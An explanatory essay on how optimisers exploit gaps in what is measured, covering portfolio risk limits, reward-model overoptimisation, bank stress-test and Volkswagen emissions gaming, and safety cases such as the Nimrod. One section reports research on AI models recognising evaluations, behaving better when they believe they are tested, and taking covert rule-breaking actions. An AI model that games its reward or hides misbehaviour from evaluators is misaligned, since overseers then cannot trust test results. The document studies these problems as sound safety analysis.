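Limiting the size of bets is an obvious safeguard. If the investor can't sell short, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR is all A, which loses 10 in the unlisted scenario instead of 160. But the optimiser still chooses the asset with the larger unlisted loss, and holds as much of it as the rule allows.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that limits like this only mask the instability, and that this is "in a way" worse than a runaway solution because people are less likely to notice it. They are right that masked instability is harder to notice, since a user would see infinite positions in the software's output. But an investor worried about catastrophes would much rather lose 10 than 160, so the limit is worth having even if the chosen portfolio makes little sense.

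Regularisation is a more flexible version of the same idea. Statisticians use it when they have too little data for the number of things they want to estimate. Instead of minimising risk alone, the investor minimises risk plus a penalty that grows with the size of the positions. A common choice adds up the squares of the holdings and multiplies the total by a constant η. For the two assets, the quantity to minimise is

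2 − k + η[(1 + k)² + k²]

and the best k is 1/(4η) − 1/2. With η = 0.1 the investor stops at k = 2 and would lose 40 in the unlisted scenario. With η = 0.5 the answer is all A and a loss of 10. Larger penalties push the portfolio towards half in each, with a loss of 2.5.

*Optimal Liquidation Strategies Regularize Portfolio Selection* (Caccioli, Still and colleagues, 2010) gives an economic reason for this penalty. Selling a large holding pushes its price down, and buying back a short position pushes the price up. If these effects are proportional to the size of the trade, their cost is exactly a constant times the squared holdings. An investor who includes this cost in the calculation no longer sees an unlimited profit. However, Caccioli and colleagues found that the penalty's effect weakens as the risk measure concentrates further into the tail, where catastrophes lie.

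Penalties on size reduce the unlisted loss in the example only because they reduce the bet. The formula does not include the sixth scenario. If A and B both lost 50 in that scenario instead, the loss would be 50(1 + k) − 50k = 50 for every k, and no penalty on the holdings would change it.

El Karoui and colleagues use a more targeted penalty, on portfolios whose estimated return and CVaR would vary most from one sample to another. In their simulations, it brought the chosen portfolios closer to the true optimum on average. But they have to estimate this variability from the sample too. In the example, A beats B by the same amount in every listed scenario, so a bigger bet adds no estimated variability. The penalty is therefore the same for every k, whether the profit is reliable or depends on a disaster not happening.

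Kondor wanted the Basel Committee to require banks to use regularisation. He compared the US housing bubble to a false arbitrage in which investors took huge positions that collapsed when conditions changed. The comparison is suggestive, but he doesn't test it. He also conceded that "no regularizer will ever replace human judgment", which is certainly true of scenarios missing from the list.

### Why a VaR limit leaves the worst cases uninsured

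A manager can create hidden risk while obeying a limit, even when the data contain no errors. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor would do under a VaR limit, where the probability of final wealth falling below a fixed floor can be at most, say, 1%. In their model the investor maximises expected utility, where utility measures the satisfaction wealth brings and each extra pound adds a little less. Markets are complete, meaning the investor can buy or sell insurance against any future state at a known price. Prices move smoothly and trading is free.

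Basak and Shapiro found that the investor divides the future into good, intermediate and bad states. In good states the limit doesn't matter. In intermediate states the investor buys just enough insurance to finish at the floor. The bad states have a total probability of exactly 1%, and the investor leaves them uninsured because insuring them costs the most and the limit doesn't depend on the size of a loss.

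The table shows an invented case with a starting wealth of 100 and a floor of 90. The investor has logarithmic utility, so each 1% increase in wealth is equally valuable.

| State | Probability | Final wealth with no limit | Final wealth with a VaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 79% | 120 | 111 |
| Poor | 20% | 70 | 90 |
| Terrible | 1% | 40 | 37 |

The investor gets the extra 20 in the poor state by accepting less in the other two. The limit makes a moderate loss much rarer and the worst loss slightly larger. A regulator who introduced the limit to prevent bank failures might make them more likely, since the largest losses are the ones that bankrupt banks.

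Basak and Shapiro recommend limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. Under their version of such a rule, losses are smaller than with no rule, which supports CVaR-style limits. The original result depends on prices moving smoothly. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, added sudden jumps to the model and found that the investor buys more complete insurance, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

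A limit on the size of losses can apply only to states that the investor has listed. Suppose an investor in a complete market assigns a probability of zero to some disaster, but other people think it possible and will pay for protection. To the investor, selling that protection seems to bring in money at no cost, so the investor will sell as much as the market allows, whatever the CVaR limit. An investor under a CVaR limit calculated from a list therefore neglects the unlisted states, much as an investor under a VaR limit neglects the worst 1% of states.

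### Objectives that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a closely related problem in AI safety. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The system keeps changing the world to increase its objective until it can't increase it any further.

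Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve the objective, so the process could not have finished.

Ending at the minimum might be harmless if the minimum is not very bad. A second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. It concerns the set of achievable states of the world that provide at least a given level of satisfaction. If this set is bounded for every level, so that no attribute in it can become arbitrarily high or low, then pursuing any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some level, the system can pursue at least one incomplete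 objective to the limit without this harm being guaranteed.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a score, and the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise those two. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot go below zero.

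| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process helps, because the website starts with too little revenue and engagement. After that, the objective keeps rising while the true value falls below where it began. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would conclude that the objective was good.

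Scenarios fit this model if we treat the result in each one as an attribute. The investor's objective includes the results in the five listed scenarios but omits the result in the sixth. Each extra unit of the bet raises each of the five listed results by 1 and lowers the sixth by 15, so the optimiser keeps increasing the bet.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for resources. Extra bank capital, for example, helps in both listed and unlisted crises, so pressure to hold more of it does not trade one off against the other. The theorem applies when an optimiser can improve the listed results at the expense of the unlisted ones, and an optimiser with enough options will usually find a way to do that.

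### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers are about how much optimisation it takes to turn a useful measure into a harmful one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example about training a chatbot that can give three answers. A reward model, which is a program that predicts which answers people will like, scores each answer.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it before training | True quality | Reward |
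|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, average quality is about 0.74, and higher rewards go with higher quality because the third answer is too rare to affect the correlation much. Training that only maximises the reward makes the chatbot give the third answer every time, and quality drops to 0.4. An evaluator who tested the reward model on typical answers would have found little wrong with it.

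Whether this happens depends partly on the size of the rare errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about measures that equal the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough compared with very large true values, selecting for high scores still works. As large errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. Omitting a catastrophe produces the harmful kind of error, because it changes only a few scores but changes them enormously.

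*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want, more than any realistic list of goals or scenarios could hold. But the paper also proves that even a crude objective can improve on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. Similarly, in the website example, stopping at the midpoint would have given the best possible result.

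These results are about models, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not make every measure harmful. The effect depends on the measure, the environment and the options available. The paper advises checking a measure under the same optimisation pressure it will face in use. A bank would do this by calculating the CVaR of the optimiser's chosen portfolio on scenarios that were not used to choose it.

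The remedies in this literature resemble those in finance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists ensembles, which combine several reward models, and pessimistic adjustments to the reward. Taking the lowest of several scores is much like taking the worst of several distributions in Max-ES. It helps only if at least one model gives the bad answer a low score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective at regular intervals as circumstances change. In their model, if the updates come often enough, the person can keep gaining even when the system behaves as badly as its current objective allows. The website's designers could add diversity to the objective once they saw diversity falling. An investor who holds A and has sold B short gets no such warning, because the bet pays steadily until the sixth scenario occurs.

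## How banks, carmakers and AI models adapt to a known test

An optimiser that minimises CVaR drifts towards risks missing from its list of scenarios, because it counts only the losses in the listed ones. Organisations that face an official test have a similar reason to adapt to it, and some have cheated. Others have got flattering results through a series of choices that each looked reasonable. AI models can fit a test merely because their training resembled it.

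### Loss models in the European bank tests

In the European stress tests, supervisors write the scenario, but each bank uses its own models to calculate what it would lose. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) investigated whether banks had changed those models between the 2014 and 2016 tests in ways that made their losses look smaller.

The study used the 2014 results to estimate how projected loan losses depended on the scenario and the riskiness of the loans. It then applied that relationship to the 2016 scenario to estimate the losses the old models would have produced, and compared these with the losses the banks reported. Suppose a bank projected a loss of €4 billion in 2014. Its old model would have projected €6 billion under the 2016 scenario, but the bank reported €4.5 billion. The new scenario added €2 billion to the loss, and changes to the model removed €1.5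 billion.

Model changes reduced losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have raised them most, so losses changed less from one test to the next than the scenarios implied. The effect was stronger at banks that relied more on the internal ratings-based approach, which lets a bank use its own estimates of default risk to calculate its capital requirement. In a column about the study, Niepmann and Stebunovs concluded that some banks had made the 2016 test significantly less stringent "by manipulating the results".

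That conclusion goes a little further than the pattern supports. The €6 billion in the example is an estimate, and it is used to calculate both effects. If the old model would have projected €5 billion, then the scenario added only €1 billion and the model changes removed only €0.5 billion. An overestimate makes both effects look larger, so such errors could produce some of the pattern even among banks that had changed nothing.

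Banks could also produce the pattern without trying to deceive anyone. If a bank's staff look for faults in a model only after it projects a surprisingly large loss, they will mostly correct faults that overstate losses. Each correction may be an improvement, yet the models as a group become too optimistic. Supervisors who review the changes one at a time would find little to object to.

### Predictable results in the United States

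The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data from the banks, so a US bank can't revise the model to get a better result, but it can learn what result to expect. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) compared the published results of four rounds of tests, starting in 2009. The correlation between successive rounds grew over time, and the losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both tests. They also found high correlations between losses under different scenarios in the 2014 test, and recommended more varied scenarios.

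The correlation shows that the later tests added little to what the earlier ones had already shown about which banks were weak. It is not evidence that banks were gaming the test, because a bank that holds much the same loans as last year and faces a similar recession should get a similar result. Correlation also ignores the overall level of losses, so it would not change if every bank's losses doubled. But a bank that can forecast its result that well may also be able to work out which assets would improve it.

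### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest case of deliberate cheating. US regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They published the results in 2014 as *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.

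On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars met the limit in the laboratory. A third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the road as well, which made it hard to argue that no diesel car could comply in normal driving.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back at other times. The agency's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

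The researchers found the problem by measuring the same emissions under conditions that Volkswagen's engineers had not prepared for. A stricter limit would not have exposed the software, because the cars could have met it in the laboratory and still polluted on the road.

Carmakers adapted more slowly to the official fuel consumption test. According to the ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), new European cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. A car with an official consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres would have used about 7.1 litres in 2015. Carmakers didn't need hidden software for this, because the rules let them choose favourable tyres for the test car and start with a fully charged battery. Over the same years, the EU introduced binding carbon dioxide targets, which made each small advantage more valuable.

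Some of the gap is not due to adaptation. The old test ran with the air conditioning off, for example, so even if a carmaker had ignored the test, its cars would have emitted less in the laboratory than on the road. But such a large increase in the gap over fourteen years is hard to explain without adaptation.

In 2017 the EU introduced a laboratory test that was much closer to real driving, but the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption then began to widen again. Using fuel records from German drivers, the ICCT found that it grew from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to about 14% for those registered in 2022.

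### When hiding the test helps

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, studied when a bank regulator should keep its test secret to prevent banks from adapting to it. In their theoretical model, banks can game the test if they know how the regulator will calculate their losses, but secrecy may lead them to avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

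An invented example shows how the two problems arise. A bank can make a new kind of loan that would earn it £3 million more than a safe one. If the regulator's model judges the loan too risky, the bank fails the test, which costs it £10 million. The model is secret, and the bank thinks it has a 40% chance of failing. Its expected gain is

3 − 0.4 × 10 = −1

so it doesn't make the loan, even if the economy would be better off with it. If the regulator publishes the model, the bank makes the loan whenever the model passes it. This includes loans that pass only because the model understates their risk.

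The regulator can keep the model secret and make the test easier instead. If the chance of failing drops to 20%, the expected gain becomes 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1, and the bank lends. Leitner and Williams show that an easier test can solve the problem of excessive caution in this way, but that some disclosure may still be best, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk. If the model is secret and the chance of failing is 40%, a bank that would earn £9 million from the loan expects to gain 9 − 0.4 × 10 = 5, so it lends whether or not the loan would fail the test. If the regulator reveals that the loan will fail, the bank faces the full £10 million cost and does not lend. Disclosure can also be best when a shortage of capital does little damage, since gaming is then less harmful.

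Their answer therefore lies between full secrecy and full disclosure, and depends on how much banks want to take risks and how costly a failure would be. The Federal Reserve's policy was also in between for several years. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Fed described its models only broadly until 2018. From 2019 it published more about certain equations and important variables, and showed the models' projections for hypothetical groups of loans, but did not reveal the models in full.

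### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish

In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish all the models it uses to project banks' losses and revenues, and to take public comments on both the models and the scenarios. It would publish full documentation of the models by 15 May each year, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that this was a matter of due process. In the Federal Reserve's press release (2025) on the proposal, she said regulators should not set capital requirements in a way that is "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), she also complained that the results swung unreasonably from year to year and that there was no meaningful way to appeal. She was disappointed that it took the industry groups' lawsuit to make the Board act.

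The due process argument is serious. A bank may have to raise billions of dollars because of a secret model, and if the model contains a mistake, the bank cannot point it out. Volatility is a weaker reason to publish the models, because the Board's plan to average two years of results would reduce the swings even if the models stayed secret.

Barr set out ten objections in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to buy hedges that reduce losses in the test but would be unrealistic to maintain in a crisis. If many banks did this, they would all hold the same assets, creating a new danger for the financial system. Barr also feared that banks would put less effort into their own risk management and rely on the Federal Reserve's models, a situation he called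 a "model monoculture".

He also objects that banks commenting on a model will challenge the parts that overstate losses but not the parts that understate them, so each round of comments tends to push capital requirements down. The same one-sided search for faults could explain the European results. The first consultation on the scenarios fits his prediction, but it is weak evidence because it received only five comments.

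Barr thought annual consultations would also make the models slow to change. OFHEO had earlier set out its default model in a published regulation and never updated it. That is only one case, and OFHEO's rules were much more rigid than the Federal Reserve's, but it shows that publishing a model does not ensure that anyone will correct it.

The Board proposed to change the models as well as publish them. According to Barr, if it had used the new models of credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 test, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, or roughly $115 billion in total. The Board argued in its proposal that a new revenue model would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use banks' own estimates of some of their income and costs, which banks would have a reason to make more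 optimistic. Using those estimates would give American banks some of the freedom that European banks have in their test.

He also defended cautious assumptions in the models, which he thinks help make up for the test's omission of knock-on effects between banks. These assumptions are a crude allowance for the missing scenario, since they aren't based on the size of the missing losses. But removing them without adding the scenario makes the test less safe.

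Nobody has measured how much gaming the new rules will cause. Barr noted that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much capital requirements would fall as a result. He added that the Board could not take the models back if publication turned out badly. That was a good reason to publish them in stages.

The results of the 2026 test do not settle the dispute. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Board reformed the system in 2020. But the Federal Reserve (2026) had decided to keep using most of the 2025 models while it reviewed the comments, so the new models can't explain much of the improvement. A milder scenario is a likelier cause, since Barr had described the draft scenario as one of the less stressful to date. 鲍 reports that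 after the results came out, the amount banks paid out through dividends and share purchases broke the 2019 record.

The final rules of September 2026 closely follow the proposal. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. It expects no material effect on overall capital requirements, but Barr still expects banks to become less resilient. The trade groups welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate. The Board has not settled how to model banks' income from sources other than interest, and it opened a 60-day consultation on this along with the final rules. Barr had objected to relying on banks' estimates in this area, among others.

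Even after all the rules take effect, it will be hard to tell gaming from ordinary changes in the banks' business. A study like Niepmann and Stebunovs's could help by checking whether banks moved towards the assets that the published models treat most leniently.

### AI models that recognise a test

AI developers test a model before release by placing it in invented situations and recording how it behaves. The results are less informative if the model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

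In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. A model's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

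A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, so developers also count how often models mention it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its published report on the model's safety results, reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. The count misses any case in which a model recognises a test without saying so.

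By early 2026, AI models remarked on being tested often enough to interfere with the tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card (2026), Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model made such remarks so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

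To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers suppressed activity patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with the idea of being tested. The model then misbehaved more in some tests, though its behaviour was generally no worse than that of earlier Claude models.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained models to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But mentions of being tested also became more common in the trained model's output. When the researchers varied whether the model treated a situation as a test, it took fewer covert actions if it did and more if it did not. Some of the measured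 improvement may therefore not carry over to real use, although the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

A simple formula shows how recognition can distort a result. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, a its rate of misbehaviour in those, and b its rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the rate in unrecognised tests. A developer who knew the share of tests recognised could correct for this, but that share is uncertain because the model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it. The unrecognised tests may also be unusual, so the misbehaviour rate in them may differ from the rate in real use.

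Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe, because a model that takes a situation for fiction might assume that nobody will get hurt and behave worse. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, it could behave either well or badly elsewhere.

### Training on cases like the test

A model can also do well on a test without recognising it, if its training covered similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) by testing older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could misbehave.

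Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits, which examined its behaviour in other situations. The researchers also tried training that looked quite different from the test. Teaching the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though it never faced a dilemma itself in that training. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

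Statisticians call the first result overfitting, meaning that a model has learned features of its training examples that do not hold more widely. Nobody involved wanted to mislead anyone. If Anthropic had looked only at the original test, the narrow training would have seemed to work. Separate audits revealed the difference between the model's behavior on that test and its behavior elsewhere, much as road measurements did for Volkswagen's cars.

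The broader training is encouraging, because developers who can change a model's behaviour in situations unlike the training examples may also be able to change it in situations nobody has listed. But the experiments used older models, and the audits also tested only situations that people had chosen.

### Remedies for gaming, drift and overfitting

Volkswagen's employees chose to cheat, so penalties can discourage others from doing the same. Unannounced checks also work well against deliberate gaming, because a cheater has to know when a test is happening. In 2017 the EU began to require road tests for nitrogen oxides as well as laboratory tests. The rules at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, which was still far less than the Jetta had emitted.

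Fines are much less useful when no single decision is wrong. Punishing a bank for revising its model after a bad result may also discourage honest corrections. It would be better to require banks to review their models on a fixed schedule and to look for faults that overstate risk as well as those that understate it. Supervisors can also compare the total effect of the changes with actual loan losses. For cars, the equivalent is to keep measuring the gap between test results and road results, and to tighten the test's rules when it widens.

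A developer can address overfitting with broader training and with tests that differ from anything used in training. Overfitting isn't dishonest, so there is no misconduct to punish or reverse. Keeping the test secret helps here too, but only while the developer doesn't use the results to make decisions. A developer that uses the hidden test to choose which version to release has started to optimise against it.

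Evaluation awareness is harder to classify, because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test without anyone having arranged it. Hiding the test questions does little if the model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before. Developers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use, though privacy and the rarity of serious misbehaviour limit what they can learn. They cannot make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, because ordinary use contains no examples of it.

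## How a safety case turns a list of hazards into a claim of safety

A test result alone does not show that a system is safe to use, so a safety case must also explain why the result is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It spread to North Sea oil platforms after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha in 1988, killing 167 people. British safety rules had traditionally specified which precautions companies must take. A company that has to write a safety case must instead identify and list its own hazards and show that it controls them.

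### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the owner of an office building has to write a safety case for a new lift. The owner starts with a top claim that the lift is acceptably safe for carrying up to eight people between the floors of this building. The number of people and the building are part of the claim's context. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, argued that nobody can make a case for safety without stating the context, because a lift that is safe for office workers may not be safe for moving pianos. The owner must also define "acceptably safe". In Britain this usually means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so that any further precaution would cost far more than the improvement is worth.

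The next step is hazard identification. *CAP 760 Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, covers brainstorming, failure-mode analysis (asking how each part could fail) and a more structured team review called a hazard and operability study. The results go into the hazard log. According to *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a UK Ministry of Defence procedure, engineers should update the log throughout a system's life and record what they decided, when and why.

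The lift's log has three entries.

| Hazard | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cable breaks | Spare cables, and a brake that grips the rails | Load tests, inspection records |
| The doors open between floors | A lock that releases only when the lift is level with a floor | Tests of the lock on every floor |
| The lift overruns the top floor | A switch that cuts power to the motor | Tests at full speed |

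For each hazard, the owner needs an argument that the evidence shows the control works. For example, a certificate showing that a lift's cable held two tonnes is useful only if the owner also explains that the full lift weighs less than one tonne.

### The claim that the list is complete

Suppose all three arguments are sound. The owner still can't conclude that the lift is safe without two more claims:

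- the risks that remain after the controls are small enough when added together;
- the lift has no other way of seriously hurting anyone.

Adding up the remaining risks is fairly simple. If each hazard has a remaining probability of one in ten million per year, three hazards come to about three in ten million, and 300 come to about three in 100,000. The claim that the log lists every hazard is much harder to support. Suppose a fire on the third floor damages the call button there, so the lift carries its passengers to the fire and opens its doors. A log that covers only failures of the cables, the lock and the switch would miss this hazard, because all three are working.

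Authors can hide this gap with the word "identified". Kelly warned about safety cases whose authors claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and then refer the reader to the hazard log. Authors who had identified no hazards could truthfully make the same claim.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military aircraft, is more open about the need for a complete list of hazards. In its worked example, an operator claims that flying orders deal with the hazards. The manual points out that this assumes someone has identified every credible hazard, and that the operator must justify the assumption elsewhere in the case. The example therefore leaves out the justification for the hardest claim. The manual also reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed many real safety cases and found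 that some omitted major hazards because no one had identified them.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, require authors to state the claim openly. Whenever an argument divides a claim into parts, they want a "side-claim" that the parts cover the whole, with its own support. The lift's owner could offer several kinds of support:

- a record of the methods used to look for hazards, which shows that the search was careful but not that it found everything;
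- accident reports from other lifts, which are strong evidence for an old technology and weak evidence for a new one;
- comments from the people who operate and repair lifts, who know how people really use them;
- a review by someone who had no part in writing the log.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking whether a piece of evidence would fit the opposite claim just as well. Suppose the owner thinks the log is equally likely to be complete or to lack a serious hazard, and a reviewer then finds nothing missing. If the reviewer would overlook a gap 80% of the time, the probability that the log is complete rises only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. If the reviewer would overlook a gap 20% of the time, it rises to 83%. A clean review is therefore weak evidence unless the owner knows how good the reviewer is at finding gaps.

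An engineer can occasionally rule out a kind of accident without listing the ways it could happen. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear explosion at a civil power station, which is impossible because the core does not contain enough fissile material. Most hazards do not have a simple limit like this.

In aviation, engineers seem to be better at meeting safety requirements than at finding the right ones. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to earlier mistakes in deciding which hazards exist and how to control them. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

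### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. This was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (October 2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment where a very hot air duct ignited it. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system to put it out. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending it in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The valve and the duct may both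 have worked as designed during the accident.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence team finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the summary republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these, Hazard H73, was the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much work remained. The ministry's team later classed H73 as "tolerable", and QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

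The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in what the safety case contained about the duct and the fuel system.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment to detect and put out fires protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
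| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected some of these errors, but few of them knew that the safety case existed. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials had signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

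Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, which had distracted the ministry from safety. He was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He had good grounds, although it is easier to be certain after an accident. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that fuel running along the fuselage could get back inside. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, part of the hot duct had burst on another Nimrod.

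The hazard log included the duct fire, H73, but listed safeguards that did not exist and, later, the wrong rating. It omitted how fuel from the valve could reach the duct. The ministry's team looked at H73 and closed it by calling it tolerable, so a rule that somebody must close every hazard before an aircraft flies would not have forced any further look at it.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and call them "risk cases", a name that did not last. According to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

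### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Haddon-Cave proposed the new name because he thought people who write safety cases set out to show that a system is safe instead of asking why it might not be. He called the results self-fulfilling prophecies. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a similar criticism of the whole method in 2011. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Buhl and colleagues cite her among critics who think safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

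Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety cases for decades, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main dangers, but they think the method can correct for them. In their version, Assurance 2.0, a case's authors and reviewers attach "defeaters" to the argument, which are specific reasons why part of it might fail. Before finishing the case, its authors must either refute each defeater with a separate argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers can see which doubts the authors have already considered.

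A reviewer of the lift's safety case might challenge the claim of completeness with the defeater "a fire could damage a call button and bring the lift to the burning floor". The owner could answer it by making the lift return to the ground floor and stay there whenever the fire alarm sounds. The reviewer might then ask what happens if the ground floor is on fire, and the owner would have to improve the answer. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe eliminative argumentation, in which the people writing a safety case start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

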